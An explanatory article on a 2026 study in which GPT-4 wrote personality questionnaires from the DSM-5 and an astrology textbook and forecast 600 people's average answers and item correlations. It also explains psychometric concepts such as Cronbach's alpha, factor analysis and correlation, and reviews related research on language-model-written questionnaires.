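# The 2026 study in which GPT-4 predicted how 600 people answered personality questionnaires

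## How personality questionnaires work and how they are judged

A personality questionnaire is a set of short statements about habits, feelings and dealings with other people. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, and psychologists combine the ratings into scores on a few traits, such as extraversion or conscientiousness. Writing a good questionnaire is slow, because nobody knows whether the statements belong together until several hundred people have answered them. In August 2026, Rotem Monsa, Aviv Zohar and Shahar Arzy of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem published a study in iScience that used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. GPT-4 wrote two questionnaires and predicted the pattern of answers before 600 people filled them in.

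### Items and ratings

Psychologists call each statement in a questionnaire an item. GPT-4 based one of its questionnaires on the DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. The publisher's release, online as Therapy Toronto's *ChatGPT can generate personality tests and predict people's responses*, includes two of the items, "often suspects others' motives" and "finds it easy to trust people". Respondents rated each item on a Likert scale, which here runs from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

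A suspicious person will tend to agree with the first item and disagree with the second. On a scale of suspicion, "finds it easy to trust people" is therefore a reverse-worded item, and researchers subtract each answer to it from 6 before adding up the score, so that a 2 becomes a 4. They mix the two kinds of wording because some people agree with almost anything they read. If every item were worded in the same direction, those people would score high on the trait whether or not they had it.

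The item mean is the average answer to one item over all respondents, and it may be far from what most of them answered. The same can be true of the group's average trait score, where each person's score is itself an average of several items. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 518 people who had taken a ten-item version of the Big Five Inventory (BFI), an established questionnaire for five broad traits. The group's averages ran from 2.63 for agreeableness to 3.35 for openness, all close to the middle of the scale. But the standard deviation for conscientiousness, roughly the typical distance between a person and the average, was 1.30 on a scale four points wide. Guessing the average for every respondent would therefore often have been wrong by a point or more, even though the guesses would have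 matched the group average exactly.

### Correlations over people and correlations over items

A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of values rise and fall together. At 1 they rise in perfect step, at -1 one falls as the other rises, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation between them. For paired values x and y, with averages x̄ and ȳ, the formula is

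r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

The same formula serves for very different comparisons. Here are invented answers from five people to three items:

| Respondent | Often suspects others' motives | Finds it easy to trust people | Enjoys company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Item mean | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

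Take the first two columns and pair the answers person by person. The formula gives -3.8 / 5.2, or -0.73. This is an item correlation: a correlation over people, between their answers to two items. It means that the more suspicious respondents are mostly the less trusting ones. (Reverse the second item and the figure becomes +0.73.)

Suppose that someone who has never seen the answers predicts the three item means as 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6. The correlation over items between these guesses and the true means in the bottom row is exactly 1, even though every guess is 0.4 too low, because r measures only whether the values rise and fall together. Someone can also predict the means well and the item correlations badly, because the means don't depend on which respondent gave which answer. If the answers within each column are shuffled so that they land on different people, all three means stay the same,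 but the item correlation of -0.73 can vanish or change sign.

A forecaster can also predict the correlation between each pair of items. Researchers then correlate the predicted values with the observed ones across all pairs. Fifty items have only 50 means but form 1,225 pairs. Hommel and Arslan, in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, measure their model's accuracy this way, against item correlations from human data.

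A correlation across items depends partly on how varied the items are. If a questionnaire mixes statements that nearly everyone accepts with statements that nearly everyone rejects, a forecaster can score well just by sorting the statements into those two groups. A high correlation of this sort is therefore not evidence that a model can tell people apart.

### Internal consistency

Items that measure one trait should correlate with each other, and internal consistency is the strength of that tendency. The usual index is Cronbach's alpha, which the American psychologist Lee Cronbach introduced in 1951. One way to picture it, which *We Can Do Better*, a primer on scale construction, recommends, is to split a six-item scale into two halves, check how well the halves agree, and repeat this for all ten possible splits. Alpha is the average of the ten estimates. In its standardised form it needs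 only two quantities, the number of items k and their average correlation r, with reverse-worded items already flipped:

alpha = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 3 / 3.7, or 0.81. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.1 give 1 / 1.9, or 0.53. Tavakol and Dennick (2011) report in *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* that researchers accept values between 0.70 and 0.95, so only the first scale would pass.

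The formula also shows that adding items of the same quality would raise the second scale's alpha. Forty items that correlate at only 0.1 reach 0.82, slightly higher than the ten better items. Length can also hide the fact that a scale measures several unrelated things. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, a review of clinical scales, cites an example from the psychologist Jose Cortina in which the items fall into three independent groups and correlate at 0.30 within each group. Alpha is 0.28 with six items and 0.64 with eighteen, though the longer scale is no more coherent. A very high alpha is also suspicious, because the easiest way to get one is to ask the same question ten times in slightly different words. Tavakol and Dennick mention 0.90 as a recommended maximum. They also stress that alpha describes the answers of a particular sample, so researchers should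 recalculate it each time they give the questionnaire.

### Factor analysis and validity

Alpha uses only the average correlation between items, so it doesn't show whether the items fall into separate groups. For example, two six-item questionnaires can both have an average correlation of 0.3, and therefore an alpha of 0.72. In the first, every pair of items correlates at 0.3. In the second, items 1 to 3 correlate at 0.6 with each other, as do items 4 to 6, but items from different groups correlate at only 0.1. The second questionnaire measures two things, even though its alpha is the same as the first's.

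Researchers find this out with factor analysis. In exploratory factor analysis, they don't specify in advance which items belong together. A program searches the table of item correlations for a small number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that would account for most of the correlations. Each item receives a loading on each factor, a number that shows how strongly the item is related to the factor. The second questionnaire would have a factor structure of two factors, with three items loading strongly on each.

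The researcher still has to decide how many factors to keep and what to call them. In *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, Cutler and Condon (2022) reran a classic analysis of 435 personality adjectives using principal components analysis, a method closely related to factor analysis. The five dimensions that the original researchers had kept accounted for 22.4% of the variation in the ratings. The first two or three stayed much the same regardless of how many more Cutler and Condon extracted, so it is debatable whether the fourth and fifth are needed.

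In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher first specifies which items should load on which factor. The program then calculates the correlations this structure would produce and compares them with the observed ones. A large gap is evidence against the proposed structure, but a small gap is weaker support than it seems, because a different structure might have fitted equally well.

None of this establishes validity, which is whether a questionnaire measures what it is supposed to measure. People might answer ten statements about a love of cycling very consistently, but their answers would not measure honesty. Tavakol and Dennick note that an instrument must be reliable to be valid, but can be reliable without being valid. Researchers therefore need evidence from outside the questionnaire. They check whether its scores agree with those from an established questionnaire for the same trait,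 or whether they predict something the trait should influence, such as depression or well-being. The second check is less independent if people report their depression on another questionnaire. An item about feeling low will correlate with a depression score partly because the depression questionnaire contains nearly the same item.

### From the dictionary to the Big Five

The five traits of the BFI came from a list of words. According to the lexical hypothesis, people have coined words for the personality differences that matter most in social life, so a dictionary contains a rough inventory of personality. John, Naumann and Soto (2008), in *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*, describe how psychologists used this idea. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert went through an unabridged English dictionary and collected almost 18,000 terms that could distinguish one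 person's behaviour from another's. Raymond Cattell took the 4,500 that described stable traits and reduced them to 35 variables, largely because factor analysis of a bigger set was too laborious at the time. He believed he had found 12 factors, but others who reanalysed his correlations could not confirm them. In 1961 Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal found five recurrent factors in data from eight samples.

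Everyone was still working from Cattell's short list, so the five factors might have been a product of his choices. Lewis Goldberg tested this by having people rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives, and the same five factors appeared. Goldberg had named them the Big Five to convey how broad each one is. Their current names are extraversion (talkative, assertive), agreeableness (cooperative, trustful), conscientiousness (orderly, dependable), neuroticism (easily upset) and openness (intellectual, independent-minded).

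The Big Five structure replicates better in some languages and cultures than in others. John and colleagues report that in Dutch the fifth factor leans towards unconventionality and rebelliousness instead of intellect and imagination. Cutler and Condon list several attempts outside Western cultures that failed to find the familiar factors at all. Even so, Zhu and colleagues describe the Big Five as the most widely accepted framework in personality psychology, and new questionnaires are usually judged against it.

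### What a language model could learn from text

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns to predict text from an enormous quantity of human writing. If the lexical hypothesis is right, that writing contains a lot of information about which traits go together: people who call someone suspicious in one sentence are more likely to add "guarded" than "carefree" in the next. A system that predicts such sentences well must have learned some of the pattern. Monsa argues similarly in the publisher's release, which Therapy Toronto carries, that because language reflects personality traits, models may have learned the structure of personality "as a natural byproduct of their training".

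Cutler and Condon tested the idea on DeBERTa, an earlier and much smaller model. They gave it sentences about someone's personality, each containing one of the 435 adjectives and two blanks, and recorded the numbers the model used to represent the blanks. They treated adjectives that produced similar numbers as correlated. The first three factors matched those from human ratings with congruence coefficients of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. By the convention they adopt, only the first reaches even "fair similarity", which starts at 0.85. Neuroticism and openness appeared weakly and inconsistently.

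Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025) got a less favourable result in *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*. They had a program sort 2,818 trait adjectives into clusters by similarity of meaning, again using a language model's numerical representations. The tightest cluster held words such as "unlovable", "unattractive" and "incompetent", which share a negative prefix as much as a trait. When they sorted 300 questionnaire items into five clusters, four of the Big Five appeared but extraversion did not. Cutler and Condon recovered extraversion well, so the two failures are not evidence of a single gap in what text contains. Clustering is also cruder than factor analysis, because it puts each word in exactly one group.

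The strongest support comes from Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026). *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* used a public data set of 77.4 million ratings of fictional characters to calculate how 385 traits correlate across the characters. The researchers then had the model Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct write responses in the manner of people at opposite ends of each trait, and calculated the difference in its internal activity between the two ends. The relations among these differences matched the relations in the human ratings, with a correlation of 0.77 over pairs of traits. The prompts named well-known characters, which might have helped the model. When the researchers left the names out, the correlation on a subset of 220 traits fell from 0.775 to 0.635. But the human ratings are of fictional characters, and people may not describe themselves in the same pattern.

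A model might also have learned the Big Five from psychologists' writing, since its training text probably includes textbooks, papers and the questionnaires themselves. Hommel and Arslan warn that OpenAI's models have presumably seen existing items side by side. A model could therefore do well on the BFI partly from memory. Newly written items are a fairer test, though a model that has read about the Big Five could still apply the theory to them.

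The lexical hypothesis gives a reason to expect good predictions only of item correlations, because it concerns which traits go together. The average answer to "often suspects others' motives" depends on how common suspicion is and how readily people admit to it, and a model would have to learn both from something other than which words appear together.

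## The two questionnaires GPT-4 wrote and what 600 people's answers showed

Monsa, Zohar and Arzy wanted to find out how much GPT-4 had learned about personality from ordinary text, and whether psychologists could use it to write a questionnaire from any source. Monsa, the lead author, is a postdoctoral researcher in medical neuroscience, and the team came from the Hebrew University's medical school and computer science faculty. The paper came out on 6 August 2026. Monsa told The Jerusalem Post that the team had started about three years earlier, when language models were less advanced. The results here come from that interview, the publisher's release and press reports, which disagree on one important point.

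### From source text to questionnaire

The researchers gave GPT-4 excerpts from the DSM-5's descriptions of personality disorders, and GPT-4 turned them into questionnaire items. The two items about suspicion and trust, for example, came from the section on paranoid personality disorder. GPT-4 then wrote a second questionnaire from an astrology textbook that assigns traits to the twelve signs of the zodiac. It also estimated how people would answer both questionnaires before 600 adults filled them in along with the BFI. The researchers could then compare all three on the same people.

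The source for this questionnaire about ordinary people was a manual of mental disorders. According to the publisher's release, the researchers assumed that normal traits and personality disorders lie on one continuum. On this view, paranoid personality disorder is an extreme form of a suspicion that everyone has to some degree, so an item about suspecting others' motives should also distinguish ordinary people from each other. If the assumption were badly wrong, nearly all of the 600 people would reject nearly every item, leaving little variation to correlate.

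Monsa and colleagues chose the astrology textbook because they wanted two texts that describe personality in rich detail but differ as much as possible in their scientific grounding. Monsa told The Jerusalem Post that astrology was "a negative control", a case where researchers expect no effect, included to check that their method doesn't produce one anyway. The method could easily have produced one here, because GPT-4 might write such similar items under each heading of a source text that any heading would look like a coherent trait. If the traits of the fire signs had been as closely related to each other as those of a group of personality disorders, the coherence of the DSM-5 questionnaire would have been weak evidence for any conclusion.

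### Which answers went together

The DSM-5 sorts ten personality disorders into three clusters, one of which contains the avoidant, dependent and obsessive-compulsive types. The release says the DSM-5 questionnaire showed high internal consistency within "personality clusters", which are probably these three. For example, people who described themselves as avoidant also tended to describe themselves as dependent. The release compares the result to that of the BFI. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* is more modest, calling the consistency "decent". Some of the consistency may also come from similar items in different sections. Fear of rejection is part of the description of an avoidant person and fear of abandonment is part of that of a dependent one, so items from the two sections could closely resemble each other.

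The astrology questionnaire had weak internal consistency, as the researchers had expected. Astrologers group the twelve signs into four elements. Aries, Leo and Sagittarius, for example, are fire signs. Monsa explained the weak consistency by saying that the traits in the fire group "don't actually go together in real population".

The items themselves may have been good, because poor grouping alone can lower alpha. Suppose a questionnaire has 27 items, nine on each of three traits, and two items correlate at 0.4 if they concern the same trait and at 0 if they don't. If someone splits the items into three groups without regard to trait, so that each group has three items on every trait, only 9 of the 36 pairs in a group concern the same trait. The average correlation within a group is then 0.1, and alpha is 0.50. Grouping the same items by trait, with the same answers, raises the average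 to 0.4 and alpha to 0.86.

Something similar seems to have happened with the astrology items. TechRadar reports that they formed broad groups resembling established personality dimensions instead of grouping by the four elements. The control therefore worked for the four element headings, since GPT-4's writing style alone did not make them look coherent. But it also showed that a source text with the wrong theory of personality can still yield items that fall into a familiar pattern.

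The DSM-5 questionnaire did less well in confirmatory factor analysis than on internal consistency. According to TechRadar, neither of GPT-4's questionnaires fitted its intended structure as well as the BFI did. A questionnaire can have high consistency and a weaker fit because alpha is calculated for one group of items at a time, while confirmatory analysis also includes the correlations between groups. For instance, people who suspect others' motives may also avoid company. The DSM-5 puts paranoid and avoidant personality disorder in different clusters, so a link between particular items of the two would weaken the fit even if each cluster were internally consistent.

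It is hard to tell whether the weaker fit is due to GPT-4 or to the manual. The psychiatrists who wrote the DSM-5 caution in it that researchers have not consistently validated the three clusters, so even a questionnaire that matched the manual exactly might not fully fit people's answers. The BFI also had an advantage because psychologists wrote it after finding the five factors in people's ratings, whereas GPT-4 started from the manual's headings.

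### Depression, anxiety and well-being

Monsa and colleagues also checked whether the answers predicted what they call life outcomes, including depression, anxiety and well-being. In this statistical sense, answers predict depression if knowing them improves a guess about how depressed someone is, even if the depression began before they answered.

The accounts disagree about how well the questionnaires predicted mental health. According to the release, both predicted depression, anxiety and well-being about as well as the BFI. TechRadar also reports comparable performance across many outcomes, but adds that the astrology-based measures did worse on mental health. Depression and anxiety are mental-health outcomes, so both statements can't be true of the same analysis.

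The release's claim and TechRadar's might be true of different scores. In Taiwan, 蕃新聞's *研究發現 ChatGPT 能在受試者參加前 預測人格測試結果* (2026) reported that individual items from both questionnaires predicted the outcomes about as accurately as the BFI. If "worries a lot" is related to anxiety, a statistical model can give that item a large weight and the other items in its element none. A score for the whole element averages the item with others that have no relation to anxiety, which loses much of the information. The astrology items could therefore have matched the BFI when used individually but fallen behind when combined into element scores. This is a guess, and until someone confirms it, TechRadar's narrower claim is safer to rely on because it distinguishes between kinds of outcome, while the release makes one general statement.

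There is also a reason to expect the astrology questionnaire to do worse on mental health. The BFI has a scale for neuroticism, and the DSM-5's descriptions of personality disorders often mention fear, shame and feelings of inadequacy. Questions about these things come close to asking whether someone is anxious or depressed, which makes the DSM-5 questionnaire's success less impressive. An astrology textbook probably says less about distress.

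### Why items from a false theory can work

Items from an astrology book had some predictive value, but this doesn't require astrology to be true. Suppose the book describes people born under Aries as impatient, and GPT-4 turns this into an item about losing patience with slow people. The item doesn't mention Aries, so respondents rate their own impatience, and their answers are informative whatever their sign. Astrologers also describe people in the same everyday trait words as everyone else, and if the lexical hypothesis is right, those words mark real differences between people.

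The astrology questionnaire therefore tested only whether traits that the textbook puts under one element occur together in people. It didn't test whether birth signs predict personality, which would have required comparing people's birth dates with their scores. Monsa told The Jerusalem Post that astrology can't determine personality. That was the reason for choosing astrology as a control, and the 600 people's answers neither confirmed nor refuted it. Even a positive result wouldn't have supported horoscopes. Talkative people tend to be assertive, so a textbook that happened to list both traits under fire would have passed this test regardless of when such people are born.

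The astrology result also limits what one can conclude from the DSM-5 questionnaire. If items from a false theory predict some outcomes about as well as the BFI, then success at predicting those outcomes is evidence that a questionnaire's items cover things that matter, not that the theory behind it is true. Monsa expected the same of other pseudoscientific books, such as one claiming that handwriting reveals personality.

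### An oven manual and a landscape

The researchers also tried texts that, unlike an astrology book, are not about people. TechRadar names two of them, a Bosch oven manual and a description of a landscape from *The Lord of the Rings*. GPT-4 used both to write items resembling those of a personality questionnaire. In the interview, Monsa also recalled trying menus and how well a kitchen was organised.

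An oven manual contains no theory of personality, so GPT-4 must have supplied most of the psychology itself. To take an invented example, a manual might say to read the safety instructions before switching the oven on, and a system trained on many questionnaires could turn that into an item about reading instructions carefully, for a conscientiousness scale. Monsa and colleagues found that unrelated sources could lead to items that were weak in meaning, narrow or poorly connected. The source text therefore affected the items' quality, but GPT-4 did not refuse or run out of items when the text was useless.

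This is a problem for the release's idea that researchers can quickly create personality questionnaires from any source material. If a psychologist supplies a new clinical theory and GPT-4 fills gaps from its training data, the questionnaire may measure something familiar under a new name, and the wording would not reveal this. The same doubt applies to the astrology items that formed familiar dimensions. Their pattern may have come from the trait words in the textbook or from existing questionnaires in GPT-4's training data. Researchers could test this by having GPT-4 write items with no source text and measuring how far they differ from the rest.

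Brooks (2026) points out in *What Reaches Expert Review* that a fluent item can look relevant and still be repetitive, tied to a narrow setting, or closer to a neighbouring trait than to the intended one. Since a model can write hundreds of items in minutes, the slow part is now deciding which ones a psychologist should review. Some researchers leave the first round of selection to a program that converts each item into a list of numbers representing its meaning and discards items that look redundant or out of place.

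Brooks tested how much depends on that program. Two openly available models, Qwen and Gemma, wrote 32,000 items on the Big Five, and five other models converted the same items into numbers. The five gave broadly similar results for which items were close in meaning. But when Brooks assembled 40-item draft questionnaires, drafts that differed only in the conversion model shared a median of just 6 items. Screening could also remove every item on one intended aspect of a trait while the remaining items matched the planned structure better than before. Nobody had answered any of these items, so Brooks could not tell which drafts were good.

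### Other questionnaires written by language models

Psychologists had used language models to write personality questionnaires before GPT-4. Ivan Hernandez of Virginia Tech and Weiwen Nie of the test publisher Hogan Assessment Systems had one model write a million personality items and other models select those relevant to a given trait. In Virginia Tech's *Using artificial intelligence to gain insights into personality*, Hernandez says that people could not tell such items from those written by psychologists. Friedrich Götz and Rakoen Maertens used GPT-2, a much weaker forerunner of ChatGPT, and chose which of its items to keep without editing them. According to UBC Psychology, their scale performed as well as the ones psychologists already used.

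*Developing and Improving Personality Inventories Using Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Barends and de Vries, 2024), a study from the Netherlands, offers one of the closest comparisons with a human author. The researchers had ChatGPT 4.0 write a questionnaire for the HEXACO model, which has six traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. They gave it definitions of the traits and seven rules. For example, items should not repeat each other or ask two things at once, and at least one in four should be reverse-worded. ChatGPT wrote 24 items, four for each trait, and translated them into Dutch. The researchers checked the results by hand and sent back two items and eight translations.

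Each of the 682 participants answered one of three versions of ChatGPT's questionnaire, along with an established 60-item HEXACO questionnaire and a 24-item one that de Vries had written years earlier. The following figures are for the 228 people who got the first version.

| | ChatGPT's 24 items | De Vries's 24 items |
|---|---|---|
| Average alpha | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Average correlation with the same trait on the 60-item questionnaire | 0.68 | 0.72 |
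| The same correlation for honesty-humility alone | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Correlation of openness with authoritarianism | −0.20 | −0.29 |
| Correlation of honesty-humility with social dominance orientation (a preference for hierarchy between groups) | −0.24 | −0.35 |

Only the difference for honesty-humility in the third row was statistically significant. But the human questionnaire did slightly better in every row, and a modest difference can easily fail to reach significance in a sample of 228. Both average alphas are far below the usual minimum of 0.70, mainly because each scale has only four items, which cover different aspects of a broad trait. By the formula for alpha, four items with an alpha of 0.51 have an average correlation of about 0.21, and ten items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of 0.72.

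Barends and de Vries then asked ChatGPT for two revised versions, one meant to be more consistent and the other to cover the traits better. Neither was reliably better than the original. The version meant to improve coverage measured emotionality less consistently, with alpha falling from 0.53 to 0.22. The simplest way to raise consistency would have been to ask about fewer aspects of each trait, which the instructions allowed, but ChatGPT kept covering all of them. It could write items of reasonable quality but couldn't adjust them towards a statistical goal. The researchers admit that their many rules may have left it little room, and that they never gave it a target value for alpha.

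ChatGPT also made a mistake that the researchers overlooked. In all three versions, it labelled an honesty-humility item as reverse-worded when it wasn't, which left that scale with no reverse-worded items. Two specialists in personality testing had checked the items by hand, so a clinic without such specialists would probably miss these errors too.

In a smaller study, *Personality by Prompt*, De Vincenzo and Carpi (2026) had GPT-4 write two ten-item measures of the Big Five, with two items per trait. They used a minimal prompt for the first and added trait definitions from the literature for the second. They gave both measures and an established ten-item questionnaire to 111 Italian university students. The first measure's reliability, on an index similar to alpha, ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 across the traits and was consistently higher than the established questionnaire's. The definitions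 helped with agreeableness and openness, but the second measure's scales for extraversion and emotional stability were weaker.

These results are not clearly better than the Dutch ones, even though the figures look much better. For a scale of two equally good items, a reliability of 0.90 means that the items correlate at about 0.82. People then answer them almost as if they were the same question, which makes the scale consistent but narrow. Barends and de Vries had forbidden ChatGPT to repeat itself, which may explain why their scales were less consistent. The correlations between GPT-4's scales and the established ones also ranged from 0.25, where two scales with the same name have little in common, to 0.74.

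In the largest test with human respondents, 4,964 people in five nationally representative American samples answered Big Five items produced with AI-GENIE, a procedure in which a language model writes a large pool of items and a program removes the redundant and unstable ones. According to *Generative Psychometrics via AI-GENIE*, the structure of the answers was comparable to that of scales written by experts. Russell-Lasalandra, Golino and colleagues (2026) have since turned the procedure into a software package, which they present in *The Ultimate Tutorial for AI-driven Scale Development in Generative Psychometrics*.

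These models may have reproduced existing items from their training data. Barends and de Vries asked ChatGPT whether its training data contained any, and it answered no, but they could not verify this. A stronger test is to have a model write items on a subject for which few questionnaires exist. *From human artefact to machine output* (2026) describes model-written scales for trust in AI, anxiety about AI and willingness to adopt it. People's answers to the items showed good internal consistency and a clear factor structure, though the researchers still consider human oversight essential.

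Models can also write tests with right and wrong answers. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, ChatGPT-4 wrote whole tests with generally acceptable properties from a few prompts. But one had many very easy items, another was harder than the human-written original, and the originals did slightly better overall on validity.

The consistency of the DSM-5 questionnaire is unsurprising, because several groups had shown by 2026 that a language model can write internally consistent sets of items. Monsa and colleagues added a source text with a false theory as a control, and they had the same model that wrote the questions estimate people's answers.

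### Clinical use

Monsa expects clinicians to eventually use such questionnaires for diagnosis "or even treatment", once psychologists have validated them. She told The Jerusalem Post that they would be much cheaper than present methods and would help most where trained psychologists are scarce. She conceded that a model could write culturally biased, stigmatising or psychologically misleading questions, because its training text is mostly English and Western.

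Many of the places with the fewest psychologists are outside the West, where Monsa expects the method to work less well. She thinks the results would be similar for Hebrew-speaking Israelis, whom she regards as very Western, and according to the release, members of her laboratory are testing models in other languages. She also hopes that a model could pick up local ideas about personality that human psychologists overlook. However, a model with little relevant text to draw on may fall back on the Western questionnaires in its training data.

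According to 蕃新聞, the researchers stress that their results don't show that ChatGPT can make a clinical diagnosis, and that medical use would require larger samples, independent validation and an ethics review. The most important missing step is a comparison with actual diagnoses. Clinicians would interview a new group of people without seeing their questionnaire scores, and researchers would then check how often the diagnoses matched the scores. Consistent answers from 600 adults can't replace this comparison, because a clinician diagnosing a personality disorder under the DSM-5 has to establish that the pattern is long-standing and causes distress or impairment. Agreeing that one often suspects others' motives doesn't show either. Some people with the disorder may also disagree with the item because they see their suspicions as justified.

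Even a fairly accurate questionnaire could wrongly flag more people than it correctly flags. Suppose that 40 people in 1,000 have a disorder, and that a questionnaire correctly flags 85% of them and wrongly flags 15% of everyone else. It would flag 34 people who have the disorder and 144 who don't, so only about one in five of those flagged would have it. Such a questionnaire might help a clinic decide whom to interview, but a clinic without a psychologist would have nobody to conduct the interviews.

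Researchers would also need to repeat the questionnaire after some weeks or months, because a personality score that changes with someone's mood is of little use, and they would need to check that each item means the same thing to people in different countries. These checks still need human participants. In *Large language models as psychometric laboratories*, Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026) compared the students' answers to their best GPT-written questionnaire with GPT-4's own answers. They concluded that models may be useful for writing items but should not currently replace human samples in validation.

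## What GPT-4 predicted before anyone answered, and how close it came

Before the 600 people answered, GPT-4 forecast two things about each questionnaire. It estimated every item mean, on the same scale from 1 to 5 that the respondents would use. It also estimated the item correlations. Monsa and colleagues then compared the estimates with the real answers. TechRadar reports how strongly the two correlated:

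| What GPT-4 predicted | DSM-5 questionnaire | Astrology questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Item means | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Item correlations | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The figures in the second row are correlations between correlations, calculated over pairs of items. People find it hard to predict how items correlate. Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* that every AI model they tried predicted these correlations better than the vast majority of lay people and academic experts.

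GPT-4 estimated the average scores directly instead of answering the questionnaire in the role of 600 different people. It wasn't describing itself either, which would probably have given different numbers. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* describes a study in which Sophie Körner and colleagues compared the self-descriptions of seven language models with those of 70 people. The models appeared more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people.

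A language model chooses its words partly at random, so its output can vary from run to run. Monsa told The Jerusalem Post that the team repeated the prediction several times and got very similar numbers each time, so the results are unlikely to come from one lucky run. But a model can make the same mistake every time, and repeating a request doesn't show whether different wording or another model would have produced different results.

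### What a correlation of 0.85 means

Suppose a forecaster predicts the means of five items, and the real means turn out as follows:

| Item | Predicted mean | Observed mean | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| D | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| E | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |

The predictions average 3.0 and the observed means 2.9. If you subtract these averages from the two columns, multiply the results item by item and add them up, you get 1.8. The squared differences add up to 2.5 for the predictions and 1.6 for the observed means, so

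r = 1.8 / √(2.5 × 1.6) = 1.8 / 2 = 0.90

That r of 0.90 is higher than any of GPT-4's four results, yet the forecaster put A and B in the wrong order, and C and D as well. Lowering every prediction by 0.5 leaves r unchanged, although the average error rises from 0.30 to 0.40. Halving every prediction's distance from 3, so that the forecasts run only from 2.5 to 3.5, doesn't change r either.

TechRadar's summary reports the correlations (r) for the item means as "0.71 accuracy" and "0.85 accuracy", which readers could easily take to mean that GPT-4 was right 71% and 85% of the time. Calculating such a percentage would require a rule for what counts as right, such as a prediction within 0.25 of the observed mean, and r doesn't use one. The press accounts don't report GPT-4's average error in points on the scale, which would show how far off it typically was.

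Squaring r shows that a straight line fitted to GPT-4's predictions would account for 72% of the variation in the observed means for the astrology items and 50% for the DSM-5 items. If the predicted and observed means both follow a bell curve, GPT-4 would correctly pick which of two randomly chosen items people agreed with more, on average, about 82% of the time for the astrology items and 75% for the DSM-5 items. Random guessing would be right half the time.

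Chance variation in the human answers explains little of GPT-4's error. If the answers to an item have a standard deviation of 1.2, the average over 600 people typically differs by only about 0.05 from the average in the population they represent. Correlations between items in a sample of 600 are also typically within about 0.04 of their population values.

### Averages and individuals

Comparing predicted and observed means doesn't show whether a prediction is right for individual respondents. A prediction of 3 matches an item's mean if everyone answers 3, and also if half answer 1 and half answer 5, but in the second case it is wrong by 2 for every person.

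A forecaster can't work out a particular person's answers from the item correlations alone, either. The forecaster may know that suspicious people tend to be less trusting without knowing who is suspicious. The correlations would help if the forecaster had some of a person's answers and had to guess the rest. GPT-4 had nobody's answers in this study, so it could only make one estimate per item for everyone.

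GPT-4 predicted averages for single items across the whole group. When The Jerusalem Post asked how ChatGPT could know people's responses in advance, Monsa said "it wasn't one person, but a population-level response". Some of the press coverage obscured this. TechRadar announced that ChatGPT was "now predicting human thoughts", and its summary said GPT-4 had predicted "personality scores" months before anyone answered a question, but a personality score combines one person's answers to several items. PrimeTel made an even larger claim in its title, *How Artificial Intelligence deciphered the blueprint of human psychology*, and The Jerusalem Post opened by asking whether AI is clairvoyant.

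The Turkish technology site Webrazzi had a better headline, *GPT-4, kişilik testlerine verilen toplu yanıtları önceden tahmin edebiliyor* (2026), which means that GPT-4 can predict the collective answers to personality tests. The word "collective" prevents most of the misunderstanding. TechRadar's article is more careful than its headline. It reports the researchers' warning that predicting average responses doesn't establish that a questionnaire accurately measures differences between individuals, and concludes that GPT-4 can anticipate "aggregate human response patterns".

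"Population-level" here refers to the 600 people who took part, and the accounts don't describe how Monsa and colleagues recruited them. Volunteers for psychology studies can differ from the general public in age, education and many other ways. If these volunteers were unusual and GPT-4 estimated the answers of people in general, some of its apparent errors might have been correct estimates for the wider public.

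### How far flattery could explain the item means

People are more willing to agree with statements that make them look good. A forecaster who knew this could guess that "finds it easy to trust people" would get a higher average than "often suspects others' motives", even without knowing how common suspicion is.

The American psychologist Allen Edwards demonstrated the effect in 1953. One group of college students rated how socially desirable various traits were, and a second group said which ones described them. The more desirable the first group considered a trait, the more of the second group claimed to have it. The relation was strong enough to raise doubts about whether such self-descriptions measured personality at all. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes Edwards's later description of people's tendency "to attribute to themselves statements which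 are desirable" and reject undesirable ones.

Edwards's students could only say whether they had a trait, while the 600 people in Monsa's study had five options. The effect also appears with graded scales. *Social desirability in personality inventories* examined three Big Five questionnaires that use such scales, and in all of them an item's average rating was rather strongly related to its social desirability, even more so for some traits, including extraversion. The paper recommends that anyone who wants to avoid flattering self-descriptions look first at the most popular items.

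Language models can easily rate how flattering each item is, which is the other half of this explanation. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) had models rate 100 published personality items from 1 to 9 for desirability, with instructions taken from earlier studies of human raters. Each model rated the full set 30 times, in blocks of 25 items, for a total of 3,000 ratings per model. The models' average ratings for the items correlated with each other at 0.993. This shows that the models judge desirability very consistently, though it doesn't prove that people would give the same ratings.

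GPT-4 could therefore have predicted the item means fairly well by ranking the statements from unflattering to flattering. It need not have done this deliberately, since the pattern is common in human writing and a system that predicts text would pick it up.

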